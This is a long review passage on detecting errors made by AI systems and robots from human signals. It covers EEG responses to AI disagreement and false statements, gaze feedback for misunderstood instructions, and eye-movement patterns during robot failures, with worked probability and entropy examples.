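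Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, tested 34 people with 560 pictures of faces, half real and half AI-generated. Participants judged each face, saw an icon showing their own answer, and 300 milliseconds later saw a robot icon with the AI's answer. A program generated the AI's answers so that they agreed with the participant's on a random 75% of trials and disagreed on the rest, but participants believed that the AI was making its own judgments.

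Disagreement changed three successive waves in the brain's response. The N2, at about 290 milliseconds, was 1.3 microvolts more negative than after agreement. The P3 had two parts. The earlier one, the P3a, which researchers link to a shift of attention, was 1.8 microvolts larger at 460 milliseconds, although the margin of error included zero. The later one, the P3b, which they link to updating what a person holds in mind, was 3.1 microvolts larger at 700 milliseconds.

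This looks much like the response to an algorithm's error in a flanker task, but the AI was no more likely to be wrong when it disagreed with participants than when it agreed. Participants were right about half the time, as if guessing, so on a random trial the AI was also right about half the time in either case. The response depended on whether the two answers matched, so it could not show which answer was correct.

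With a real AI system, disagreement does carry some information, but how much depends on who is more often right. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

P(AI wrong | disagreement) = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m].

If a person is right 95% of the time and the AI 80%, the AI is wrong in 83% of their disagreements, but if those accuracies are swapped, it is wrong in only 17%. In the second case, a detector that treated every sign of disagreement as an AI error would mostly flag correct answers. It would also miss the fifth of the AI's errors on which the person makes the same mistake, because the person would not disagree with them.

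The waveform also depended on the participant's own answer. Disagreement mainly increased the early negative wave after participants had judged a face to be fake, and the later positive wave after they had judged it to be real. A detector might therefore need the user's latest decision as an input, as well as the AI's action.

In the study by Roeder and colleagues, participants rated the AI's reliability after every 28 faces. The ratings were related to brain activity while participants were still looking at the face, before they had seen the AI's answer. The researchers had expected the P3 to track changes in the ratings, but it did not. De Visser's group did find a link between trust and the brain's response to errors, but their trusted algorithms also erred less often. In Roeder's study, disagreement was equally common throughout, and the expected link with the P3 did not appear. This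 is consistent with the rarity of errors having produced de Visser's result.

The journal *eLife* published the study as a preprint with its reviews. The editors judged it useful but called its theoretical framework and design incomplete. One reviewer objected that the person and the AI did not really cooperate, because neither decision affected the other. Another noted that the disagreements were uninformative and that people performing at chance might have been guessing. A third pointed out that the advice was only an icon changing colour, and that without a non-AI condition nobody can tell whether the effects are specific to AI.

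Roeder and colleagues replied that their participants' beliefs mattered more than their accuracy. They said that interviews after the experiment, which they promised to report in a revision, suggested that people had taken the task and the AI seriously. They also acknowledged that the task resembles an *oddball* experiment, in which a rare event appears among many common ones. Oddballs reliably produce a P3 even when nothing has gone wrong. Disagreements were rare in this experiment, and the two icons had different colours when one occurred, so a simple visual mismatch may have contributed to the response.

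### The N400 and the P600

Many AI systems produce text, and when they write a false sentence, there is no wrong movement to observe. Research on reading has identified two ERPs that might be used instead of the oERN to detect such errors.

The *N400* is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, usually over the centre and back of the scalp. Most meaningful words produce some N400, and it is larger when a word fits poorly with what came before. In 2004 Peter Hagoort and colleagues compared sentences that described Dutch trains as yellow (true), white (false) or sour (senseless). The false and senseless words both produced a larger N400 than the true one, so a reader's knowledge of the world affects the response within half a second.

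The *P600* is a positive wave at around 600 milliseconds. Researchers first associated it with grammatical errors, such as a verb that does not agree with its subject, but many have since found it after odd meanings as well. This *semantic P600* is more relevant to chatbots, because their false statements are still grammatical.

Neither wave is specific to errors. The N400 also grows when a true word is hard to predict, so an accurate but unexpected answer could also increase it. Surprise causes the same problem for the oERN.

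### Decoding reactions to text

Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, tested whether software could recognise such reactions to single words. They analysed data from 13 people who read statements one word at a time in the centre of a screen. In one task, the last word made a simple factual statement true or false, as in "A baby cat is called a puppy." In the other, participants watched short news clips about immigration, racism, gender equality or LGBTQ rights, then read comments they believed strangers had written. The researchers had selected people with egalitarian views and written the comments so that the last word made each one match or offend those views.

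For each participant, the software learned to distinguish two kinds of word. It used the average voltage at 64 electrodes in twelve 50-millisecond windows, starting 200 milliseconds after the word appeared.

| Kinds of word | Average accuracy in calibration | Participants above chance (of 13) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Morally charged or neutral | 78% | 13 |
| Making a statement false or true | 66% | 12 |
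| Morally offensive or agreeable | near chance | 1 |

The result for false statements is the most relevant to error detection. It was consistent, with accuracy above chance for 12 of 13 participants, and ten remained above chance when the researchers removed signals that probably came from the eyes and muscles. But 66% accuracy is far too low for a usable alarm. If that figure means that the software catches 66% of false statements and flags 34% of true ones, and if one statement in twenty is false, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Accuracy also fell when Gherman and Zander applied the trained software to statements they had held back. Some loss is unsurprising because the software had only about 120 examples per person to learn from, and each example consisted of 768 numbers.

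The conditions were also favourable. The false statements were obviously false, and participants had to say after each one whether it was correct, so they were reading to find errors. The researchers left out an average of 9 of the 160 statements per participant because the participant had misjudged them or was unsure about them. That made sense for training the software, but it means the result applies only to errors people had recognised.

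False statements produced a broad positive wave after 500 milliseconds in the averaged signal, instead of the expected N400. Gherman and Zander interpret this wave as a semantic P600. They suggest that the N400 was missing because no participant was a native English speaker, and people reading in a second language may predict the end of a sentence less strongly. If so, a detector trained on native speakers might work poorly for other users, even if both groups notice the same errors.

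Accuracy was highest for morally charged words, but this result is harder to interpret. The charged words came at the end of a statement, after a short pause with a cross on the screen, and were shown for a second and a half. The neutral words, such as "should" and "about", came from the middle of the statements, were shown more briefly, and carried less meaning and emotion. The software may have learned to recognise any of these differences, and Gherman and Zander do not attribute the result to morality alone.

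The comparison between offensive and agreeable comments avoids most of these problems, because both kinds of critical word came last and stayed on the screen equally long. The software succeeded for only one of 13 people, which is roughly what chance would give, since about one person in twenty passes the test by luck. A doctoral thesis by Lena Andreessen (2023) had the same outcome with data from two earlier experiments on moral reading. So the evidence so far is negative on whether software can decode a reader's objection to what an AI system says, as opposed to their noticing a false fact.

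### When an error in text begins

Unlike ordinary reading, showing text one word at a time gives the software a definite moment from which to measure the brain's response. In Gherman and Zander's experiment, that moment was when the last word appeared, because until then the statement could still turn out true or false.

A chatbot's reply usually arrives in a block or a stream, and each person reads it at their own pace, skipping some words and going back to others. The time a false word appeared on the screen is therefore a poor estimate of when someone read it. Gherman and Zander propose using an eye tracker to match each brain response to the word the person was looking at. They also tracked participants' eyes during a simulated chatbot conversation, but left that part for a separate study.

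A small calculation shows why timing matters so much. Suppose that the brain's response is a bell-shaped wave with a standard deviation of *w* milliseconds, and that its timing varies from one error to the next with a standard deviation of *j*. Averaging over many errors smears the wave out, and its peak shrinks to a fraction

w / √(w² + j²)

of its true height. If *w* is 60 milliseconds and the timing is exact, the whole peak survives. If the timing varies by 200 milliseconds, only 29% of it does. Software that looks for the response in fixed 50-millisecond windows has the same problem with every single error, because the wave may fall in a different window each time.

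An eye tracker removes only part of this variation, because it can show when a reader looked at a word but not when they realised it was wrong. A reader who sees a baby cat called a "puppy" will react almost at once, but one checking a date in a chatbot's summary may first have to recall something they read last week. A reader may also notice a contradiction between two paragraphs only on reaching the second. If the chatbot has left out an important exception, there is no wrong word to look at.

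## What a listener's eye movements reveal about a misunderstood instruction

Brain responses to an agent's errors mostly depend on the observer noticing that something is wrong, but eye movements can sometimes reveal an error the observer doesn't know about. Suppose a machine tells someone to press "the blue button on the right" in a room with several blue buttons. The person picks one, looks at it and walks towards it, believing they have understood. If it is the wrong button, the machine's instruction has failed, and the person's gaze can show this before they press anything.

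Linguists call a phrase such as "the blue button" a *referring expression*, and they call the object the speaker means its *referent*. *Reference resolution* is the listener's task of working out which object the speaker means.

### Looking at the object the speaker seems to mean

Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues (1995), in *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, tracked people's eyes while they followed spoken instructions to touch or move real objects. When told "Touch the starred yellow square", people looked at the correct block about 250 milliseconds after the end of the word that singled it out. If only one block had a star, that word was "starred", so they did not need to wait for "square".

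The eyes lag slightly behind understanding because the brain needs about 200 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement. *Eye Movements as a Window into Real-Time Spoken Language Comprehension* (Eberhard, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues, 1995) subtracted this delay and estimated that, when the decisive word was an adjective, listeners had identified the block about 75 milliseconds after the word ended.

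Gaze also reveals misunderstandings that last only a moment. Tanenhaus and colleagues told six people to "Put the apple on the towel in the box". The people had an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box and a pencil in front of them. On 55% of trials they looked at the empty towel, because they briefly thought the apple should go there. They never looked at it when the instruction was "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box".

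However, listeners sometimes look at the wrong object without misunderstanding the instruction. When the display contained two apples, people looked at the wrong one on 42% of trials, even with the clearer instruction. When they heard "the apple", it could have meant either one. A system that tracks gaze therefore has to distinguish the object a listener has settled on from the objects they are checking.

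Human speakers also watch their listeners. In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) filmed pairs in which a director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, some could not, and others recorded their instructions on audiotape. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the workspace. But directors who could see it saw the builder's hands and blocks, so this result concerns watching a listener in general rather than watching their eyes.

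### Correcting people before they act

Koller, Garoufi and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing Referential Success by Tracking Hearer Gaze*, gave a machine this ability to monitor its listener. Their participants moved through a virtual building on a computer screen, looking for a trophy in a wall safe. To open the safe, they had to press buttons on the walls in the right order, and only the system knew the order. It spoke its instructions through a loudspeaker and handled each button as follows:

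1. The system described the button in words that fitted no other button in view.
2. An eye tracker reported about every 15 milliseconds which point on the screen the person was looking at.
3. Software worked out which object in the virtual room lay at that point.
4. If the person's gaze stayed on one button for more than 300 milliseconds, the software counted this as an inspection.
5. If it was the intended button, the system responded "yes, that one". If not, it responded "no, not that one".

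The system gave no feedback until it had finished its first description, and it did not repeat itself while the person kept looking at the same button.

The third step is hard because eye trackers are imprecise and distant buttons look small. Staudte, Koller and colleagues (2012) explain the method in a companion paper, *Using listener gaze to augment speech generation in a virtual 3D environment*. For each visible object, the software calculates two angles from the viewer's position. The angle α is between the object's centre and a corner of the box around it, and reflects how large the object looks. The angle β is between the object's centre and the point of gaze. An object is a candidate if either β/α or β − α is below a threshold, and the software chooses the candidate with the smallest β. The ratio lets the gaze fall farther from the centre of a large object. The difference helps with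 small objects, because even a slight tracking error would make their ratio large.

The researchers compared this system with two others that gave the same instructions. One gave no feedback, and the other judged from people's movements whether they had understood. It waited until only one button was visible, then checked whether the person was walking or turning towards it. People could press a key to ask for help with all three systems.

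Thirty-one people each played three games, one with each system. The researchers told them that a camera was filming them and needed calibration. When asked afterwards how the systems differed, nobody mentioned eye tracking, so the players' gaze was an implicit signal.

| Feedback | First press correct, all scenes | First press correct, hard scenes | Correct without asking for help | Help requests per game |
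|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Based on gaze | 93.4% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 1.14 |
| Based on movement | 89.8% | 85.2% | 87.5% | 1.77 |
| None | 86.6% | 80.6% | 83.5% | 2.26 |

Gaze feedback cut the failure rate from 13.4% with no feedback to 6.6%. The whole gain came from hard scenes, where colour alone did not identify the button, because people succeeded every time in easy scenes with all three systems. People also succeeded more often with gaze feedback than with movement-based feedback, but that difference could be chance. They asked for help significantly less often with gaze feedback than with either of the other systems.

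The movement system gave feedback in only 78% of hard scenes, compared with 97% for the gaze system, because it often had too little to respond to. According to Staudte and colleagues, when the first feedback was negative, it came 4.0 seconds after the start of the description with gaze and 5.2 seconds with movement. People then pressed the right button 84% of the time with gaze and 68% with movement. In one example, a person was already so close to the wrong button when the movement system gave negative feedback that they pressed it anyway. The gaze system also gave negative feedback on glances that would never have led to a press, so its cases may have been easier to correct, which could explain part of the gap in correct presses.

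The comparison also depends on the eye tracker working. Koller and colleagues excluded games played with the gaze system if the eye tracker recorded an inspection in fewer than 80% of scenes. This removed 9 of those 31 games. They applied no such filter to the other two systems. The reported benefit therefore applies to people whose eyes the equipment could follow.

The games without feedback provide cleaner evidence about gaze, because the system's behavior didn't depend on where people looked. Before pressing the right button, people looked at it for 1.5 seconds on average and at other buttons for 0.2 seconds. When they failed, they looked at the right button for 0.6 seconds on average and at others for 1.9 seconds.

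The system can catch these errors by comparing the button it was referring to with the one the listener's eye movements suggest they have chosen. This works even if the listener doesn't notice the error, whereas many other signals fail in that case. Surprised looks at a failing robot, for example, come only after the person has noticed the failure.

False alarms also do unusually little harm, because "no, not that one" is still true if someone is only checking a button before ruling it out. The main drawback is time, since a successful scene lasted 8.1 seconds on average with gaze feedback and 6.9 seconds with none.

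### Predicting which object the listener has in mind

A look of 300 milliseconds is a crude test of what someone believes. Koleva, Villalba and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Listener Gaze on Predicting Reference Resolution*, built on a statistical model that assigns each object in the room a probability of being the one the listener has in mind. If *r* is the referring expression, *s* the scene and σ the listener's behaviour since hearing it, the probability for object *o* is

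P(o | r, s, σ) ∝ P_sem(o | r, s) × P_obs(o | σ).

The first factor measures how well the words fit the object, and the second measures how well the behaviour fits it. The symbol ∝ means the products have to be scaled to add up to one. The formula assumes that all the objects were equally likely at the start. If the system meant object *t*, the probability of a misunderstanding is 1 − P(t | r, s, σ).

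Suppose that a room has three buttons and the system meant the first. Based on the system's words alone, the probabilities that the listener thinks it meant each button are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But the listener has mostly looked at the second button, and the probabilities based on this behaviour are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Multiplying the two sets gives 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which scale to about 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. The probability that the listener has misunderstood is therefore about 65%.

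Koleva's group tested only the behavioural factor. The existing version used the listener's distance from each object and how visible and prominent the object was. The group added gaze features, including how often the listener had fixated an object, the longest unbroken look at it, and its distance on the screen from the point of gaze. The data were 761 episodes from the button game, each running from an instruction to a button press.

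The researchers trained and tested the model at various times before the press. Adding gaze raised its average accuracy across 25 combinations of these times from 79.3% to 83.7%. Gaze helped when more than three objects were visible but made little difference in simpler scenes. Accuracy peaked about three seconds before the press, which would leave time for a correction. The 25 combinations reuse the same episodes, so the very strong statistical result for the average is weaker evidence than it looks, but a separate test at the three-second mark also favoured gaze.

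Gaze features alone did worse than even the simplest model based on the visual scene. Where a person is looking seems useful mainly when a system also accounts for what else they could be looking at.

An accuracy of 84% would still be modest for an alarm. If people misunderstood 13% of instructions, roughly the failure rate without feedback in the button game, and the predictor flagged 84% of those and 16% of the rest, only about 44% of its alarms would be correct. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the alarm triggered a brief "no, not that one", but not if it stopped the task.

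### Shorter instructions for real objects

Virtual rooms are convenient because the software already knows where everything is. *Towards efficient human–machine collaboration* (Mitev, Renner and colleagues, 2018) moved the method to a real table. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and collected Lego Duplo pieces to build a model of their own. Each layout had 20 similar pieces, and the system asked for eight of them, one at a time. The software used printed markers on the tablecloth to work out the position of the person's head and so which piece they were looking at.

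The researchers wanted to know whether the system could start with a short instruction and use the listener's gaze to work out what else they needed. A full instruction described both blocks of a two-block piece and its place on the table. A short one was just "Pick the big red building block", which fitted several pieces. When the person looked at a wrong piece, the system either said "No, not that one!" or gave a direction, such as "Further left!" In the first experiment, two groups of 24 people each tried both kinds of instruction.

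| Instruction and feedback | Speaking (s) | Finding the piece (s) | Grasping it (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group 1: full, no feedback | 7.21 | 2.17 | 4.93 | 14.31 |
| Group 1: short, "No, not that one!" | 2.81 | 7.22 | 7.52 | 17.56 |
| Group 2: full, with directions | 7.23 | 1.27 | 4.25 | 12.75 |
| Group 2: short, with directions | 2.80 | 4.21 | 4.94 | 11.96 |

Short instructions saved time only when the feedback included a direction. They took 4.4 seconds less to speak, but people lost most of that time looking for the piece, so the net gain was 0.8 seconds, or about 6%. When the feedback was only "no", short instructions were more than three seconds slower than full ones.

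Everyone in the first group preferred full instructions, and so did 87.5% of the second group, even though it had been quicker with short ones. Mitev and colleagues suggest that full instructions were more comfortable because people could stay passive until it was time to reach for the piece.

In a second experiment, 24 new participants received only short instructions, with the two kinds of feedback mixed at random. The difference almost disappeared, with times of 12.63 seconds for a bare "no" and 12.33 seconds for directions. The researchers conclude that people engage more closely with a system when they expect useful feedback from it, even if they don't always get it. But these participants also worked through four layouts instead of two, so practice may have helped.

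This study is better evidence about efficiency than about catching misunderstandings. A person who looks at the wrong red block after a short instruction has understood it correctly, because the instruction fits that block too. The result with real objects also doesn't always hold. Mitev and colleagues mention an earlier robot that performed worse when it used listeners' gaze, and they suspect that the way it interpreted the gaze signal was to blame.

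### Gaze as a by-product or a deliberate signal

A listener may look at an object as a by-product of understanding a sentence, or may intend the look as a message, much like pointing. In *On the interplay between spontaneous spoken instructions and human visual behaviour*, Koleva, Hoppe and colleagues (2015) called these two roles "symptom" and "signal" and tried to separate them. In each of 12 pairs, one person remotely guided the other around a hall with nine tables. At each table, the walker had to find the right everyday objects among similar ones and do a small task, such as putting together the ingredients for a cake.

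The guide saw live video from a camera on the walker's head. In one condition, a cursor on the video showed where the walker was looking. In another, the researchers added 20% random error to the cursor's position, and in the third there was no cursor. They did not tell the guide or the walker about these changes.

The cursor did not make the pairs faster. A task took 64.2 seconds on average with the true cursor, 63.0 with the distorted one and 64.5 without one. Negative feedback, such as "no, the other one", made up a larger share of the guides' feedback with the true cursor than without a cursor, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). The share with the distorted cursor fell in between, so the guides may have relied on that cursor somewhat less without ignoring it.

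A guide who already sees the walker's hands hovering over the table may gain little from a cursor. People may also find it hard to follow a moving cursor while planning what to say next. Computers don't have this difficulty, which may explain why listeners' gaze has helped machines but not human speakers.

The walkers' eye movements depended mainly on whether the guide was speaking, as one would expect if they were unintentional. However, they also differed between the cursor conditions just before and just after the guide spoke. Koleva, Hoppe and colleagues take the difference before speech as a sign that walkers sometimes used their gaze deliberately. This is weak evidence, because nobody had told the walkers that the guide could see their gaze. They could have worked this out from the guide's replies, but those replies could also have changed where they looked without their intending it.

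The machine studies provide clearer evidence that feedback changes gaze. In successful scenes of the button game, people looked at wrong buttons for 0.7 seconds with gaze feedback and 0.2 seconds without it. After short instructions in the Lego task, people triggered the first negative response after 2.0 seconds when they could expect a direction and after 4.1 seconds when they could expect only "no". Mitev and colleagues suggest that the participants were using their gaze to probe the system.

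Once people probe in this way, they may look at an object to check whether it is the right one, rather than because they believe it is. A system that only answers yes or no works in either case, but a model trained on the gaze of people who received no feedback could misclassify a checking look as a sign of a wrong belief.

### Instructions that fit more than one object

Sometimes a listener has no way to tell what the speaker means. In *Cognitive processing of miscommunication in interactive listening*, Roche, Zgonnikov and Morett (2021) tracked people's eye and mouse movements in this situation. A recorded speaker told participants to click on one of two coloured shapes. In 60 of the first experiment's 280 trials, the instruction fitted both shapes (for example, "Click on the red shape" when both were red), so participants had to guess.

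A second screen then showed what Courtney had seen. Sometimes she had seen different shapes, so her words made sense from her point of view. At other times she had seen the same two shapes and described them carelessly.

The researchers measured effort by the total time people spent looking at the shapes. In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 15 people, this time fell over the session in trials that followed a careless instruction but held steady after a mismatch in viewpoint. In a second experiment with 72 people, it fell in both cases, though more slowly after a mismatch. Roche and colleagues conclude that listeners put less effort into understanding a speaker who seems to make little effort herself.

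This measure adds up the looks at both shapes, so it cannot show which one a person thought Courtney meant. Mouse movements provided some evidence of indecision. In the first experiment, people who changed the mouse's direction more often on the way to a shape also looked at the shapes for longer. Staudte and colleagues noticed something similar in the button game, where confused listeners looked rapidly back and forth between buttons, but they had no general method for interpreting these eye movements.

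Gaze feedback can also miss ambiguous instructions. If two objects fit the words equally well, about half of the listeners will guess the right one and look at it steadily. The system will then respond "yes, that one", although its instruction failed to identify the object. To find the faulty wording, a system would have to detect hesitation, or compare many listeners and check whether their gaze splits evenly between the two objects.

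### When the system means the wrong object

Gaze feedback compares what the listener understood with what the system meant, so its usefulness depends on the system choosing the right object. For example, an assistant might guide a technician to one of two valves.

| | Technician looks at the valve the system means | Technician looks at the other valve |
|---|---|---|
| **The system means the right valve** | Correct confirmation | The system catches a misunderstanding |
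| **The system means the wrong valve** | The system confirms its own error | The system tells a technician who may be right to stop |

In the bottom row, where the assistant is wrong, feedback makes matters worse. A technician who trusts the assistant hears "yes, that one" just before closing the wrong valve, while one who knows better and looks at the right valve hears "no". In the second case, the technician's gaze doesn't match the instruction because the assistant made a mistake. The mismatch alone cannot show who is wrong, as was also true when people and an AI disagreed about whether a face was real.

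A system that has to plan for itself can be wrong about what the task requires, and listeners who follow its mistaken instructions perfectly will produce no mismatch. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the researchers had given the system the right answers, such as the sequence that opened the safe in the button game. To detect such an error, the system would need a sign that the listener objects to the instruction, or information from elsewhere about the right answer.

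Often the system has no specific object to compare the listener's gaze with, because an instruction such as "make the room safer" doesn't refer to any single object. When an AI agent works out of sight, there isn't even a shared scene.

Gaze can also help when the robot is the one interpreting the instruction, because it can show which object the person means. In *HEIR* (2026), a participant asked a robot to "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the same table. The robot grasped the wrong one without gaze data, but could tell which one the person meant when it had that data. These are individual demonstrations and don't measure an error rate, but they show how a robot could check its choice of object before acting.

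A robot could also show the person which object it has chosen. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the can on the left, while the robot interprets "left" from the wrong point of view. The person may not notice the mistake until the robot picks up the can. The paper proposes that the robot's screen-based eyes display a reflection of the object it is attending to. The person could then object before the arm moves, but only if they look at the robot's eyes and notice that it has chosen the wrong can.

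## How gaze changes when a robot or device makes an error

In the button game, the system could check whether a person was looking at the intended button. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong place usually has no correct answer to compare gaze with, because the mistake is in its own plan. A detector must then rely on where people look, in what order, and how often their eyes move. All of these can change when a robot or device makes an error, but how they change depends on the error.

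### Departures from the usual gaze pattern

Aronson and Admoni based their 2018 proposal on recordings of 24 people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm and spear food on a plate. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. In some conditions the robot helped steer.

When nothing went wrong, people looked almost only at the tip of the tool or at the food. If the arm blocked their view, people who had been holding their heads very still moved them left or right to see past it. People also looked at the arm's elbow when it got in the way as they tried to lower the tool, which they almost never did otherwise. Each problem occurred at least five times in the recordings.

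Aronson and Admoni proposed using such changes for *anomaly detection*. Software would learn what gaze normally looks like during a task and flag gaze that departed too far from it. Engineers would not have to foresee every failure or collect examples of each one. Where the person looked would also help identify the problem. If someone stared at the robot's elbow, the robot could briefly take over, rearrange its joints without moving the tool, and hand back control.

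This was a proposal with two kinds of example, and the researchers had not yet built a detector. The people in the examples were steering the arm themselves. They looked at its elbow because they had to move it out of the way, so someone who was only watching might not have looked there.

An unusual gaze pattern can also have nothing to do with an error. Aronson and Admoni give the example of a friend interrupting the user from the hallway. Ideally, the robot would notice this and wait, but an error detector should ignore it. In the coffee-robot study by Stiber and colleagues, even when customers were not reacting to errors, they looked away in 56% of interactions, typically because someone was passing, and leaned in for a better view in 41%. They leaned in at 47% of errors. The two leaning percentages are not directly comparable, because an interaction lasted more than five minutes and gave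 people many chances to lean in. But a detector that flagged every lean or glance away would raise many false alarms.

Anomaly detection may work better when the task is narrower. *A Real-Time Error Prevention System for Gaze-Based Interaction in Virtual Reality* (2026) applies it to people who select virtual objects by looking at them. They can select an object by accident when they only mean to look at it, which is known as the *Midas touch problem*.

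### The agent's errors and the user's confusion

People's gaze also changes when they are confused about what to do, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. In 2022 Wachowiak and colleagues compared this confusion with responses to agent errors in a collaborative task. People looked more at the agent when it made an error and more at their surroundings when they were confused. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues' summary of the study, people's gaze was more evenly spread when there was no error.

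The difference could help show whether the agent has made a mistake or the user is lost, and the agent should respond differently in each case. A follow-up from the same group, *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking*, studied people cooking with an agent in a virtual kitchen. Software used their gaze and the state of the task to predict whether the user was confused or the agent had made an error. Gaze contributed more to the predictions than the state of the task did.

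But people have a reason to look at the agent only if looking at it shows them what went wrong. If a robot drops a cup, the floor may be the most informative place to look.

### Clicks that the user did not make

A device can also err by detecting a command that its user never gave. Peacock and colleagues studied such errors in 2022 and found that people's eyes first moved more after an error and then settled. Meta's patent application *Systems and methods for using natural gaze dynamics* (2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment.

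Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes, and searched a grid of tiles for a particular shape, such as a green circle. They opened a tile by pointing at it for 1.25 seconds. If it showed the right shape, they selected it by briefly lifting a thumb from the controller. On 9 of every 60 tiles, the system selected a wrong shape by itself, usually within half a second of the tile opening. For the first half-second after a selection, the display looked the same whether the participant or the system had made it, so any difference in gaze during that time had to come from the participant.

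The analysis covered 29 people. After a real click, they kept their eyes fairly still while they checked that it had registered, then moved them to look for the next tile. After a false click, their eyes moved more at first, because they had not yet noticed the click, and less once they had.

Meta's researchers trained a simple statistical model on ten features of these eye movements, including how long each fixation lasted and how fast the eyes moved. They measured its performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen false click a higher error score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63 when it used only the first 50 milliseconds of gaze after the click, and 0.81 when it used the first 550.

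The eyes take about 200 milliseconds to react to anything, so the model's result at 50 milliseconds must reflect what the person was already doing. Someone who has just uncovered the wrong shape is about to look elsewhere, while someone who means to select a shape keeps looking at it. Gaze therefore revealed the error before the person noticed it, as it did when people in the button game looked at the wrong button.

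However, this early signal is useful only when a device registers an action as the user's, because it relies on the user's gaze to show that they didn't intend that action. When a robot acts on its own plan, there is no supposed user action to check.

The rules of the task may partly explain the later signal. After a false click, people could not open any other tile until they had reopened the wrong one and deselected it, which gave them a reason to keep looking there. The researchers did test whether the need to find another tile after a real click explained the difference. The model did about equally well on real clicks that ended a round, when there was no next tile to find. Some false clicks had also come just as the pointer was leaving a tile, so the researchers changed the timing, repeated the experiment with ten of the participants, and found similar gaze patterns.

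In the study by Meta's researchers, a model trained on other people did about as well as one trained on the user's own data. In the study by Mohamed Selim and colleagues, personal models were clearly better at detecting disagreement with a caption. People's gaze may be much the same when they check a click but differ more when they compare a sentence with a picture. The amount of data may also have mattered, because Meta's researchers found that more data would have improved their personal models.

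### Solving puzzles with a failing robot

The experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues concerns a robot's own actions. Each of the 27 participants wore eye-tracking glasses and sat across a table from a robot with an arm. The participant and the robot took turns placing pieces to fill in four tangram silhouettes: a rocket, a rabbit, a turtle and a cat. The robot placed four of the seven pieces in each puzzle and the person placed three.

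The robot failed once per puzzle, in one of two ways. In a *pause*, which the researchers call an executional failure, it stopped for 15 seconds with its gripper around a piece it was about to pick up, then carried on. In a *wrong placement*, which they call a decisional failure, it put a piece where another belonged, waited five seconds, then picked it up and moved it to the right place. The wrong placement added 16.5 seconds to the robot's turn.

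Each participant experienced both failures twice, once with the robot's first piece and once with its third, and the order varied between participants. The robot apologised after each failure to the first 13 participants but not to the other 14. The apology made no detectable difference to gaze, which is unsurprising because it came only after the failure.

The researchers measured gaze from the moment the robot began to move until it had placed the piece and returned to its starting position. They had usable recordings from 26 people.

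| Measure | Pause, compared with a normal turn | Wrong placement, compared with a normal turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between all areas | More | More |
| Gaze shifts to the robot's body | More | No detectable difference |
| Share of gaze on the robot's body | Higher | No detectable difference |
| Transition entropy | Lower | Lower |
| Stationary entropy | No detectable difference | Lower |

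During a pause, people seem to have looked up at the robot as they might look at a colleague who has suddenly stopped moving. In one half of the participants, 27% of gaze shifts away from the gripper went to the robot's body (its face and torso) during a pause, compared with 12% in normal turns. In the other half, the figures were 23% and 14%.

Participants did not look at the robot in this way after a wrong placement. The mistake was on the table, and the robot's face gave no information about it. Yet they rated the robot as less skilled after wrong placements than after pauses, even though wrong placements had less effect on how they looked at the robot.

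Where people looked also depended on when the robot failed. They looked more at the puzzle when the robot failed on its first piece and more at the robot when it failed on its third. A detector trained on failures at the start of a task might do worse on later ones.

### Transition entropy

The two entropies in the table measure how orderly a person's gaze is. Suppose that a person looking at area *i* next looks at area *j* with probability p_ij, and that a share π_i of all their looks go to area *i*. The usual definition of *transition entropy* is

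H_t = −Σ_i π_i Σ_j p_ij log₂ p_ij.

The inner sum, with its minus sign, measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the present one. The outer sum averages this over the areas. The result is in bits, and it is zero if the next area is always certain. *Stationary entropy* ignores the order and measures only how evenly the looks are spread:

H_s = −Σ_i π_i log₂ π_i.

Tabatabaei and colleagues counted only shifts of gaze from one area to another. With three areas, such as the gripper, the puzzle and the robot's body, each look can therefore be followed by a look at either of the other two. If a person always chooses between those two with equal probability, each choice has an entropy of one bit, so H_t is 1. The looks are then spread evenly over the three areas, so H_s is log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

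Now suppose that the robot is putting a piece in the wrong place, and the person looks back and forth between the gripper and the puzzle. From either one, they look at the other 90% of the time and at the robot's body 10% of the time. From the body, they return to the gripper or the puzzle with equal probability. About 45.5% of their looks then go to the gripper, 45.5% to the puzzle and 9% to the body. A choice with odds of 90 to 10 is worth 0.47 bits, so

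H_t = 0.91 × 0.47 + 0.09 × 1 ≈ 0.52.

The stationary entropy falls as well, but only to 1.35.

One measure can also be low when the other is high. A person who always looks from the gripper to the puzzle, then to the robot's body and back to the gripper has a transition entropy of zero, although their looks are spread as evenly as possible across the three areas. The same may have happened to a lesser degree during the pauses, when gaze followed a more predictable order but did not become detectably more concentrated.

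Entropy also doesn't depend on how often the eyes move. The person who looks back and forth between the gripper and the puzzle could shift their gaze 20 or 60 times and the entropy would be the same. In the tangram experiment, people made more gaze shifts during failures, but the shifts were more predictable.

### Longer failures and gaze counts

Tabatabaei and colleagues compared the number of gaze shifts per turn and mention no correction for turn length. The robot's failures made its turns longer, and people usually make more gaze shifts when they watch for longer.

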